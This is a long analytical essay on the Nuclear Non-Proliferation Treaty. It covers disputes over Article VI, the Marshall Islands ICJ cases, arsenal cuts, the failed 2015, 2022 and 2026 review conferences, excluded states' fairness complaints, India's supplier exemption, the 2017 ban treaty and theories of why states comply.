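Ford has the better case on the text and the drafting history. The negotiators decided against promising particular measures, and even Sweden said a promise to reach agreements would hardly be feasible. But they did not decide that effort without any result would be enough indefinitely. A state that negotiates in good faith is by definition trying to reach an agreement, so in most situations it would have to behave the same way under either reading. The readings differ when an honest negotiation fails, but the usual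 complaint has not been about such failures.

The narrow reading is weakest when nobody negotiates. Ford accepts that even "a complete lack of negotiations" would not by itself put any particular state in breach, because that state's potential partners might be at fault. Each of the five could then blame another indefinitely, and none would ever be in violation. He allows that critics might arguably find the parties "somehow collectively" in breach, but the treaty has no means of holding a group responsible.

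### The Marshall Islands cases

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, sought a binding answer by filing applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, an analysis by the law firm Fietta, explains that China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had made no general declaration accepting it and did not consent to these cases. That left the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan. Of these three, only Britain is a party to the NPT, so only its case could have tested Article VI directly.

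The Marshall Islands' case against Britain ended on 5 October 2016 without a ruling on disarmament. The judges split eight to eight on Britain's objection that no dispute had existed between the two countries, and the president's casting vote upheld it (International Court of Justice, *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction*, 2016). The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, reports that the votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven. In a dissent published by the court, one judge found evidence of a "nascent dispute" with Britain over Article VI before the application.

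The court did not rule on the substance, so its 1996 advisory opinion remains its main statement on Article VI. No international court has found a nuclear-weapon state in breach of that article.

### Cuts, pledges and new weapons

The nuclear-weapon states' best evidence is the number of weapons they have dismantled. By Ford's figures, the American arsenal peaked at 32,500 warheads in 1967. The Soviet arsenal peaked at 36,300 in 1980, when the United States still had 24,300, for a combined total of about 60,600. Later estimates by the Federation of American Scientists suggest that the world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Korda's count for January 2026 was 12,187 across all nine nuclear-armed states. The counting methods differ, but this is about four-fifths lower than either earlier total.

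As a reminder of what the larger arsenals were for, Ford notes that American planners estimated their 1961 war plan, if fully executed, would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. He thinks anyone who predicted in the late 1980s how far Washington and Moscow would reduce their forces might have seemed mad.

The Soviet arsenal kept growing for at least ten years after the treaty entered into force, although the parties had promised in Article VI to negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date". The deepest cuts came after the Cold War, which suggests that the end of the rivalry did more to reduce arsenals than the promise did. Arms Control Today's *Looking Back at the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, an interview with the American negotiator Lawrence Weiler, argues that the treaty helped indirectly by becoming the "bedrock" for the agreements that later made large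 reductions possible. That is plausible, since neither superpower would have cut so deeply while other countries were building bombs.

The parties have twice agreed on next steps towards disarmament. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference adopted thirteen practical steps towards that end. The results have been poor. One step was to bring into force START II, a treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, but it never entered into force. Another was to bring into force the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would outlaw all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. Negotiations on a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons had not begun when Harries wrote in 2015. The informal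 halt to nuclear testing has done better, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020 and President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

Whether the thirteen steps bind states is also disputed. Ford maintains that they were a political declaration in a conference report. In his view, carrying them out shows good faith, but ignoring some of them does not in itself violate the treaty.

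In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, in which the nuclear-weapon states promised to speed up progress on the steps agreed in 2000. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, remembers that the hall broke into applause. No review conference since has agreed on a substantive document.

The United States and Russia signed New START in the same year. It limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, and it expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it, Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether an arsenal of that size would suffice now that China's is growing as well. According to Kimball, the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce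 theirs.

Russia has proposed that it and the United States observe the old limits for another year while they explore a new agreement, and China has urged the United States to consider this. The United States prefers talks that include China. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, replied in April 2026 that the United States was trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others, and that China "has no interest" in such talks. All three governments can at least begin to defend their positions on the narrow reading of Article VI.

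Meanwhile all five are investing in their nuclear forces, though in different ways.

- China is enlarging its arsenal, and in July 2026 it carried out its third missile test over the Pacific.
- France plans to enlarge its arsenal too. President Emmanuel Macron announced this in March 2026, together with a "forward deterrence" policy meant to strengthen the security of other European states.
- Britain abandoned a planned reduction to 180 warheads in 2021 and raised its ceiling to 260. It is also building new missile submarines.
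- Russia has been replacing its Soviet-era missiles and submarines with new types.
- The United States is replacing its missiles, bombers and submarines, and plans a large expansion of its missile defences under the name Golden Dome.

Replacing an old missile does not increase the number of warheads, and every nuclear-weapon state will do it as long as it intends to keep a working arsenal. The excluded states object to that intention. The Chinese and French increases are harder to defend because they conflict with even the modest aim of ending the arms race.

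### Three failed conferences

The review conferences were supposed to keep pressure on the nuclear states to disarm. A 1967 British briefing that Harries found in the archives suggested telling the West Germans that reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, asked what would happen if a review found the results unsatisfactory, and nobody had an answer. Conferences work by consensus, so a dissatisfied state can block the final document, but blocking it does no harm to a state that did not want the document anyway.

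At the first review conference, in 1975, non-nuclear states complained harshly about the lack of disarmament. But disarmament was not the immediate cause of any of the three review conference failures since 2010.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, recall that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Britain and Canada took the same side. The scholar William Potter considers it misleading to blame the three countries for the failure. In 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, Russia alone refused a text that mentioned its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

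Disagreement over Iran prevented consensus in 2026. The last draft's paragraph on compliance with safeguards ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on this language. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, the conference president, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward, so neither the United States nor Iran had to block it in public. The United States then proposed adopting the part about improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran opposed that.

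The resistance to disarmament was a separate matter, and it had done its work before the last day. The five argued openly about one another's arsenals for four weeks. Yet according to Flatoff and Kimball they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first version and the fourth revision:

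- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- a successor to New START
- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- a halt to producing material for weapons
- legally binding assurances that nuclear powers will not attack states without nuclear weapons
- the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons

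The last of these was what several governments had wanted on record when they agreed to make the treaty permanent in 1995.

The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" instead of negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that this paragraph was weaker than Article VI itself because it did not call on the five to negotiate on disarmament. Earlier drafts would also have required the five to report on their progress for open discussion in every review cycle. Elbahtimy, who attended the final day, writes that the late version limited this to the next cycle, in a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded campaign groups and other outsiders.

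The other states did keep, against American opposition, a passage calling on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the CTBT and to refrain from testing. The draft also reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) nonetheless judged the draft a significant weakening of earlier promises.

If Washington and Tehran had agreed on the paragraph about Iran, the conference might have adopted the draft, as the American delegate said his government had been ready to do. It might also have failed over something else, since South Korea was unhappy that a passage on North Korea's weapons had been removed, and European states were unhappy that the draft no longer included the specific safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Either way, the nuclear-weapon states would have promised very little. Elbahtimy noticed that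 many of the treaty's usual supporters had become indifferent to whether the document passed.

The outcome of a review conference is a poor measure of disarmament. In 1985, with nuclear arsenals near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated and the conference reached consensus. The three recent failures came when the world had about a fifth as many warheads. The result seems to depend more on whether the major powers want the meeting to succeed, and on which war is under way, than on the size of arsenals.

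### In what sense the promise is unmet

The nuclear-weapon states have long maintained that they are making good-faith efforts to disarm, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) summary of the debate. Their defence is better than critics usually allow. They have given up most of the weapons that existed in the 1980s, which few people expected when the treaty was signed. The preamble links disarmament to an easing of tension and more trust between states, and in 2026 there is little of either. American diplomats explained as early as 1962 that no nuclear power would give up its deterrent unless it was confident that potential aggressors had disarmed too. A rapid American withdrawal from nuclear deterrence might also lead allies such as Japan or Germany to reconsider their promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, which would defeat the treaty's main purpose.

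The nuclear-weapon states largely create the security conditions that they cite as a reason to delay disarmament. Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war then became a reason not to extend New START. China's build-up makes American planners want more weapons, and Chinese officials cite American programmes to justify their own. Agreement is also possible during periods of tension, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on nuclear forces in the middle of the Cold War. If disarmament must wait for good conditions, and the five states decide when conditions are good, they can postpone it indefinitely without renouncing it.

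Kimball concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. As a legal conclusion, this goes further than the evidence supports. On the narrow reading, a critic would have to prove that a particular government acted in bad faith, and the United States and Russia can each point to an offer the other did not accept. On the broad reading, the five have plainly not fulfilled their duty, but that reading rests on an advisory opinion, and the one case that might have confirmed it against a party to the treaty ended on a preliminary point, without a ruling on the duty.

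The political promise is easier to judge. Its first aim, an early end to the arms race, was met about two decades late, and that achievement is now in danger of being undone. Progress toward the second, nuclear disarmament, was large when measured in warheads but has since stopped. But the excluded states most wanted some assurance that the inequality would be temporary, and Harries regards this as the central political contribution of Article VI. After 56 years, none of the five nuclear-weapon states has a plan to give up its last weapons, and in 2026 they would not let a conference document repeat even the statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle them to keep their arsenals forever.

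On the evening the conference closed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the five nuclear-weapon states that it was simply wrong to assume other states would keep their non-proliferation obligations if the five did not carry out their own obligations.

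## Unequal treatment and the complaints of excluded states

Nakamitsu was warning about a broken promise. Many excluded states also object to the division itself, and some of their diplomats call it "nuclear apartheid", though they have used the phrase for more than one complaint. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used it in 1998 to defend his country's nuclear tests. Nina Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, quotes two other people who used it. Dhanapala, president of the 1995 conference, wrote that non-proliferation had little hope in a world with such rules. Ali Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, applied the phrase to a plan for an international fuel bank for power stations.

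### Three complaints

Egypt's complaint is about how nuclear weapons are distributed, since its neighbour Israel has them and Egypt does not. This complaint lay behind Egypt's objection to extending the treaty in 1995, though Egypt wasn't asking for a bomb of its own. Tannenwald, drawing on the political scientist Cecilia Albin, recounts that Egypt and four other Arab states demanded that Israel join the treaty and accept safeguards, but settled for the resolution on the Middle East.

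India's complaint about the 1996 test-ban treaty (CTBT) concerns its say in the rules. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) objects to a clause that kept the treaty from entering into force until India and 43 other states had joined. He says the nuclear powers introduced it at the last minute. By then, India had already explained during the talks why it could not join. Singh argues that the clause broke international law by imposing obligations on an unwilling state. This legal argument is weak, because the clause requires nothing of India and in effect gives it a veto. The political grievance is easier to understand, since other governments had written a rule to pressure a country that had refused their terms.

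South Korea, a close American ally, complains about its standing, or how much others trust it. It wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel so that it could become a global nuclear supplier, but in 2013 it failed to get American consent. According to Tannenwald, its leaders found this deeply unfair because the United States allowed Japan and European allies to do both. The United States had some reason for caution, because South Korea had admitted in 2004 that its scientists had carried out small, undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments.

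These complaints need different remedies. Israeli disarmament would remove much of Egypt's grievance but none of South Korea's. A vote on every new rule would have helped India in 1996, but would not have protected it against China.

Tannenwald lists four grievances of her own, which cut across all three kinds.

- Some states have nuclear weapons, their allies shelter behind them, and everyone else has to rely on norms, law and morality.
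- The IAEA and the Security Council police non-proliferation, but no institution does the same for disarmament. Non-nuclear states regularly propose one, and the nuclear powers refuse.
- Safeguards are compulsory for one class and voluntary for the other.
- Suppliers are narrowing the right to peaceful nuclear energy. They increasingly want other states to buy fuel instead of making it, as the United Arab Emirates agreed to do in 2009.

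At least eighteen countries already enrich uranium, most of them rich and powerful. Tannenwald thinks the new restriction on enrichment may well be justified, but she writes that to states that don't yet have enrichment plants, it looks like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them".

### Singh's argument

India conducted five nuclear tests in May 1998, and Singh defended them in Foreign Affairs a few months later. He pointed to India's diplomatic record. By his account, India was the first to call for an end to nuclear testing, in 1954, and for a non-discriminatory treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1965. In 1978 it proposed a treaty against using them, in 1982 a freeze on arsenals, and in 1988 a phased programme to eliminate them. Under the 1988 plan, which Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented at the UN, the nuclear powers would have disarmed by 2010 and states able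 to build a bomb would have promised not to.

India had offered for decades to renounce the bomb if everyone else did. Singh starts from the same principle of equality but reaches the opposite conclusion. His argument can be set out in six premises.

1. All states have an equal and legitimate claim to security.
2. Nuclear weapons provide security, or at least the states that have them act as if they do. If deterrence works in the West, Singh asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"
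3. Nothing relevant distinguishes the states that may have these weapons from those that may not. The division is arbitrary.
4. The same rule should therefore apply to everyone. Either all states disarm, or all may seek equal protection.
5. The nuclear powers have closed off disarmament. They made the NPT permanent without conditions in 1995, and accepted a test ban only after more than 2,000 tests.
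6. India is in danger and nobody protects it. China attacked it in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan to build one, while India looked for security guarantees and found none.

He concludes that India was entitled to arm itself. He adds that the tests broke no treaty, which is true because India had signed neither the NPT nor the CTBT.

The first four premises support disarmament just as well as they support an Indian bomb, so the case for testing depends on the last two. In the fifth, Singh is right that the five nuclear-weapon states had no plan to disarm, but he also claims that the treaty's 1995 extension made their arsenals permanently legitimate, which China and Dhanapala both denied at the time. The sixth was controversial within South Asia. In the regional magazine Himal, a critique of the tests argued that India was militarily safer in early 1998 than ten years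 earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved.

The same critique points out that India's doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", so India had spent decades denying the second premise. Singh more or less admits this when he describes India's early policy as more moralistic than realistic and says the country had since become "a little more realistic".

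Security may not have been India's only motive. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security and to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". Singh himself calls nuclear weapons a key indicator of state power. He rejects the charge that the government tested to win votes, arguing that one simple device would have been enough for that. But a government can want recognition for reasons other than votes, and to the extent India's did, its complaint was about status as well as security.

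Singh's argument is also broader than he needed, since any state with a dangerous neighbour and no nuclear ally, including Iran, could make it. He accepts that Pakistan had become a nuclear-weapon state too, in the ordinary sense rather than the treaty's. He says such status is an "objective reality" and not something for others to grant. This gives him very little basis for objecting if another country tests a nuclear weapon.

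### Does anything distinguish the two classes?

The third premise matters most, because unequal rules are acceptable if they reflect a relevant difference between states. The treaty does not classify states by how responsible they are, though people often suggest that the established nuclear powers are more responsible than others. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state even though American officials had considered it so reckless that in 1963 and 1964 they discussed attacking its nuclear sites before it could test.

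The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson disputed the claim that the established nuclear powers are more responsible in his 1999 article *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*. He found four arguments in Western commentary against nuclear weapons in poorer countries: that these countries cannot afford them, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their governments lack the political maturity to control them. He then applied each argument to the established powers. The United States, for example, also had poor citizens it could have spent the money on, and it had its own nuclear accidents and false alarms. He concluded that Western commentators presented what was mostly a difference in power as a difference in character, and he called this way of thinking nuclear orientalism.

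Gusterson's comparisons reveal a double standard without showing that new arsenals are safe. India and Pakistan share a disputed border, their missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes, and they fought a war in Kashmir a year after their nuclear tests. If the old nuclear powers have been careless and lucky, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should have these weapons. Gusterson was not arguing for their spread.

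The comparison with apartheid also has limits. South Africa's black majority could not opt out of apartheid, whereas India declined to join the NPT. The treaty's division of states does not follow race or wealth either, since China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and Germany, Canada and Japan are not. Shampa Biswas, a postcolonial scholar of international relations, takes the charge of racial hierarchy seriously but is suspicious of those who made it. In a 2001 article on "nuclear apartheid" as a political position, she argued that India's Hindu nationalist government used the phrase to speak for a united nation while it excluded minorities at home.

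A better defence of the line is that it is much easier to stop a state from building its first bomb than to make a state give up its arsenal. If every additional arsenal adds to the danger, it makes sense to prevent new ones, however many already exist. This argument does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to be superior in any way, and it makes the cut-off date arbitrary only in the way that any deadline is. It justifies drawing a line in 1968, but not keeping it forever.

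Tannenwald reaches a similar view from the idea of fairness, which she defines as treating like cases alike. She argues that international rules can impose unequal duties if the inequality has "a principled basis". For the NPT, that basis is the bargain over disarmament. The arrangement loses its legitimacy if the self-interest of a powerful few replaces that bargain. She thinks this has largely happened, and that a regime meant to transform the world now manages the status quo. On this account, Singh's third premise was false when the treaty was new, but it becomes more plausible with every decade in which the five keep their weapons.

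### What excluded states gain

Some defenders of the NPT think the complaint of unfairness is beside the point. Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, observes that nobody seems to have called the Byzantine emperors unfair for keeping secret the recipe for Greek fire, an early flamethrower fuel. He accepts the possible reply that nuclear weapons are special, but thinks it weakens the complaint. If the weapons could destroy civilisation, he argues, preventing that matters far more than who has them. If they are useless, as some campaigners claim, the states without them are missing nothing. He considers an unfair arrangement that prevents catastrophe "a perfectly good solution".

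This is a strong reply to anyone who wants more countries to have the bomb. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs of opponents, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would never quarrel, but each new arsenal adds a risk of accident, theft and misjudgement. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might prevent wars, because even a small arsenal deters attack. Singh, who also believes that deterrence works, could have made the same argument.

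Ford's reply is much weaker as a defence of the five. If only the danger matters, their arsenals matter most, because they have nearly all the warheads. He acknowledges a real moral question about whether anyone should have nuclear weapons, and says only that fairness is irrelevant to it. But many excluded states are not asking for a bomb. Some conservative critics call the grievances "a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous weapons, and Tannenwald replies that states that aren't seeking any weapons regularly voice them. Ford's essay uses the same phrase, but allows that the complaint may also express "genuine resentment".

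Excluded states also benefit from one another's restraint. In 1967, before the NPT existed, Latin American governments agreed to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region. Every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually ratified it (Anduiza, 2026, *Latin America's Long Game*). For a country such as Chile, the main effect of giving up the bomb is that Argentina and Brazil have given it up too. This benefit depends on geography. Egypt's most powerful neighbour has nuclear weapons, as do two of India's, which largely explains why both countries have complained so persistently.

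Other excluded states depend on an ally's weapons for protection. About thirty countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, rely on American guarantees and have less reason to want a bomb. Singh complained that nuclear protection covered Europe, the Americas and much of Asia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. He overstates the coverage by counting Latin America as protected because its states belong to the Organization of American States, which is hardly a nuclear guarantee. He also says little about India's choice to stay out of alliances, though he mentions its earlier alliance with the Soviet Union. Still, alliances answer the complaint only for the states that have them. For the others, they add a middle class of states that have no bomb but are protected by an ally's.

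### India's punishment and exemption

India's treatment after its tests shows how a complaint about distribution can turn into one about standing. The device it tested in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment and fuel. In 1992 the group decided to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear facilities were under safeguards. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons programme, so it lost access to most of the world market.

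India and Pakistan faced further penalties after their nuclear tests in 1998. The Security Council called on both to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT. The United States ended most aid and military sales to them and opposed loans to them from international banks, and Japan froze new aid. The United States lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when it was looking for partners for the war in Afghanistan and had also come to see India as a counterweight to China.

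In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan for full civil nuclear cooperation. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It kept the other eight and its weapons plants closed to inspectors. It also repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons.

The plan needed the consent of the suppliers' group, which had 45 members and decided by consensus. At a first meeting in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others held out for an end to trade if India tested again and for the exclusion of enrichment and reprocessing technology from the deal. They gave way after heavy American lobbying, and on 6 September the group exempted India from its rule. The exemption did not require trade to end automatically after another test.

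States that had opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection and renounced nuclear weapons had reason to object, because India now got the same access to the nuclear market while doing neither. Under a principle adopted in 1995, new customers should first accept full safeguards and make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but many of the governments that adopted it set it aside in 2008. Critics also feared that imported fuel would let India save its scarce domestic uranium for bombs.

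The exemption was for India by name, though it could have set criteria for any state to meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Tannenwald writes that non-nuclear states see India and Israel, which have nuclear weapons and are outside the treaty, receiving favours, while Iran, a member, suffers for trying to do "more or less" what they did. This comparison is not entirely fair, because Iran had promised not to build a bomb and India had not. But that difference strengthens her other point, that states learn from such exceptions that staying outside the treaty has benefits.

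Supporters of the deal also had a case. India was never going to disarm alone, and inspections at 14 reactors were better than inspections at a handful. India also had a good record of not selling weapons technology, unlike Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, supported the agreement for similar reasons. But supporters could not explain to Brazil or South Africa, which had given up their programmes, why India had done so well after keeping its own.

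India could buy nuclear fuel again, even from Canada, which agreed in 2015 to sell it uranium. Its standing had risen, but it still had little say. When it applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, China blocked the application, insisting on criteria that would apply to every country outside the NPT.

### A rule that is the same for everyone

India had sought a place in the privileged class, but a much larger group of excluded states tried to write a rule that treated every state equally. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) applies the same prohibitions to all its members and recognises no nuclear-weapon states. Its main terms are these:

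- No member may develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so.
- No member may allow another state to station nuclear weapons on its territory.
- A nuclear-armed state can join before disarming, but must take its weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them by a deadline under a verified plan. The members later set the limit at ten years, with a possible extension.
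- Members must help victims of nuclear use and testing in their own territory, and states that have used or tested nuclear weapons have a responsibility to assist affected members.
- A two-thirds majority of members can adopt an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. Nobody has a veto.

The two groups' inspection duties still differ slightly, but this time the stricter duties fall on states that have had nuclear weapons. Those states must accept safeguards that can detect undeclared nuclear activity, while a state that never had nuclear weapons need only keep its existing safeguards, or accept the basic kind if it has none. Critics have called this lower requirement a missed chance to make the stricter Additional Protocol compulsory.

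In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021. It now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN report. The president of the General Assembly called this a majority of the world's countries, which is true only if the count includes states that have signed but not ratified. The parties include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had also resisted or criticised unequal nuclear arrangements in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

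None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they never intended to, because a ban was incompatible with the deterrence they credited with keeping peace in Europe and North Asia. India stayed out too, although the treaty is the kind of universal, non-discriminatory rule that Singh had said India wanted. Japan, South Korea and America's NATO allies have not joined either, because a member could hardly keep relying on another state's nuclear threats.

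The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gives its members an equal say and equal standing only among themselves. It has not changed the distribution of weapons, and nearly all its members had already renounced them under the NPT. Its supporters do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but they hope to stigmatize nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties did landmines and cluster bombs. They also hope to deprive the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT of the argument that it made their arsenals respectable.

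The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, told delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons "in perpetuity" without ever using them "defies credibility". The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and calls on all other states to join the treaty.

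Parke (2026) leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition that promoted the Nuclear Ban Treaty. Her *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* describes the highest attendance of any treaty meeting so far and a plan for winning new members. The members also agreed on a voluntary mechanism for matching offers of help with the needs of victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 46 states that attended as observers.

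The consensus contrasted with the NPT conference six months earlier, but it was easier to reach because no party had an arsenal to defend. The declaration did not ask for wider access to nuclear weapons. The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) notes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that the declaration lists talk that makes proliferation seem normal among the alarming developments of recent years, alongside the modernisation of existing arsenals.

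Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Japan did not attend, and that Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, criticised her native country for its absence. She thought Japan had a special responsibility to tell the world what the survivors had experienced. Kawasaki writes that some people in Japan now want to relax the country's long-standing policy against nuclear weapons on its soil, in case the United States wants to deploy a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia.

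## Legitimacy and compliance: whether states obey unequal rules less

Many governments in the ban treaty have called the NPT unfair for decades but still obey it, and none is known to be building a bomb. Nakamitsu implied in her warning that they might eventually stop obeying it. Whether they do depends on why states obey the NPT.

### Three reasons to obey a rule

The political scientist Ian Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons a state may obey a rule. It may fear punishment (coercion), calculate that obeying serves it better than breaking the rule (self-interest), or believe that it ought to obey (legitimacy). Legitimacy in this sense depends on what governments believe, so a rule can be legitimate to them even if an outsider thinks it very unjust. A government's belief that it ought to obey may come from what the rule requires,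 or from who made it and how.

A state complies when its conduct matches the rule, whatever its motive. One country might want a bomb but expect an embargo if it started work on one, a second might have no use for a bomb while its neighbour has none, and a third might think such weapons immoral. An IAEA inspector would file the same report on all three. If the threat of an embargo lapsed, the first would reconsider. If the neighbour began a weapons programme, the second would start one too. The third might still comply in both cases.

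Hurd expects each motive for compliance to show in how states behave. Where order rests on coercion, enforcers spend heavily on surveillance and punishment, and compliance falls when states are not being watched. Where it rests on self-interest, members keep recalculating and leave as soon as they find a better option. Where it rests on legitimacy, states obey out of habit, and disobeying takes a special decision. The NPT shows signs of all three. Governments pay for inspectors and threaten sanctions, some two dozen states hedge, and many others have never seriously considered building a bomb.

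The motive in a particular case is much harder to establish. Hurd considers how often states comply, what reasons they give, what excuses they make when they break a rule, and whether others defend a threatened institution, and he finds that each kind of evidence can be read in more than one way. A very high rate of compliance fits all three motives, and leaders have obvious reasons to misdescribe their own. But he also objects to assuming coercion whenever legitimacy is hard to prove, because coercion needs proof too.

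*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, a literature review, sorts scholars' explanations into five categories: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits of membership, and domestic politics. Only the explanations based on norms directly concern legitimacy.

### What the claim requires

The claim that unequal rules weaken compliance needs three premises.

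1. Excluded states think the regime unfair.
2. That belief alters what they decide to do.
3. The change shows up as noncompliance, and not only as protest.

The complaints of India, Egypt, South Korea and many others leave little doubt about the first premise, although states protected by an ally's nuclear weapons feel the unfairness less. The other two premises are much less certain.

Unfairness could affect at least three decisions a state makes: whether to build nuclear weapons, whether to leave the treaty, and whether to accept stricter rules such as the Additional Protocol. Only building weapons while a member is strictly noncompliance, but a regime can also weaken when states lawfully leave or refuse stricter rules.

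The claim that states obey unequal rules less is also hard to test, because the treaty's two classes have been the same since 1970 and apply to every member. The inequality alone therefore cannot explain why one state built a bomb and another did not. A proper test would need to measure how unfair different governments thought the treaty was at different times, and compare that with what they did. The main studies of proliferation do not measure perceived unfairness.

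### Does membership prevent weapons programmes?

By 2016, thirteen statistical studies had asked whether NPT members were less likely than other states to seek or get nuclear weapons. Six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compiled this tally for their own study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines both the tally and the study. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a research institute in Washington.)

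All these studies are hard to interpret because states choose whether to join the treaty. Some members never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, and inspections then made it harder to build. In a third group, a new government regrets its predecessor's signature but fears the alarm that leaving would cause. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three appear in the data as members without a bomb. Asking governments would not help, because one that wants a bomb has good reason to deny it.

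Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in three steps.

- They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in a given year, judging by its characteristics.
- They matched pairs of cases that looked alike on this estimate and on other variables, except that one state had joined and the other had not. Each case was one country in one year.
- They compared how often the members and the non-members in this matched sample pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

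A state outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a state inside it.

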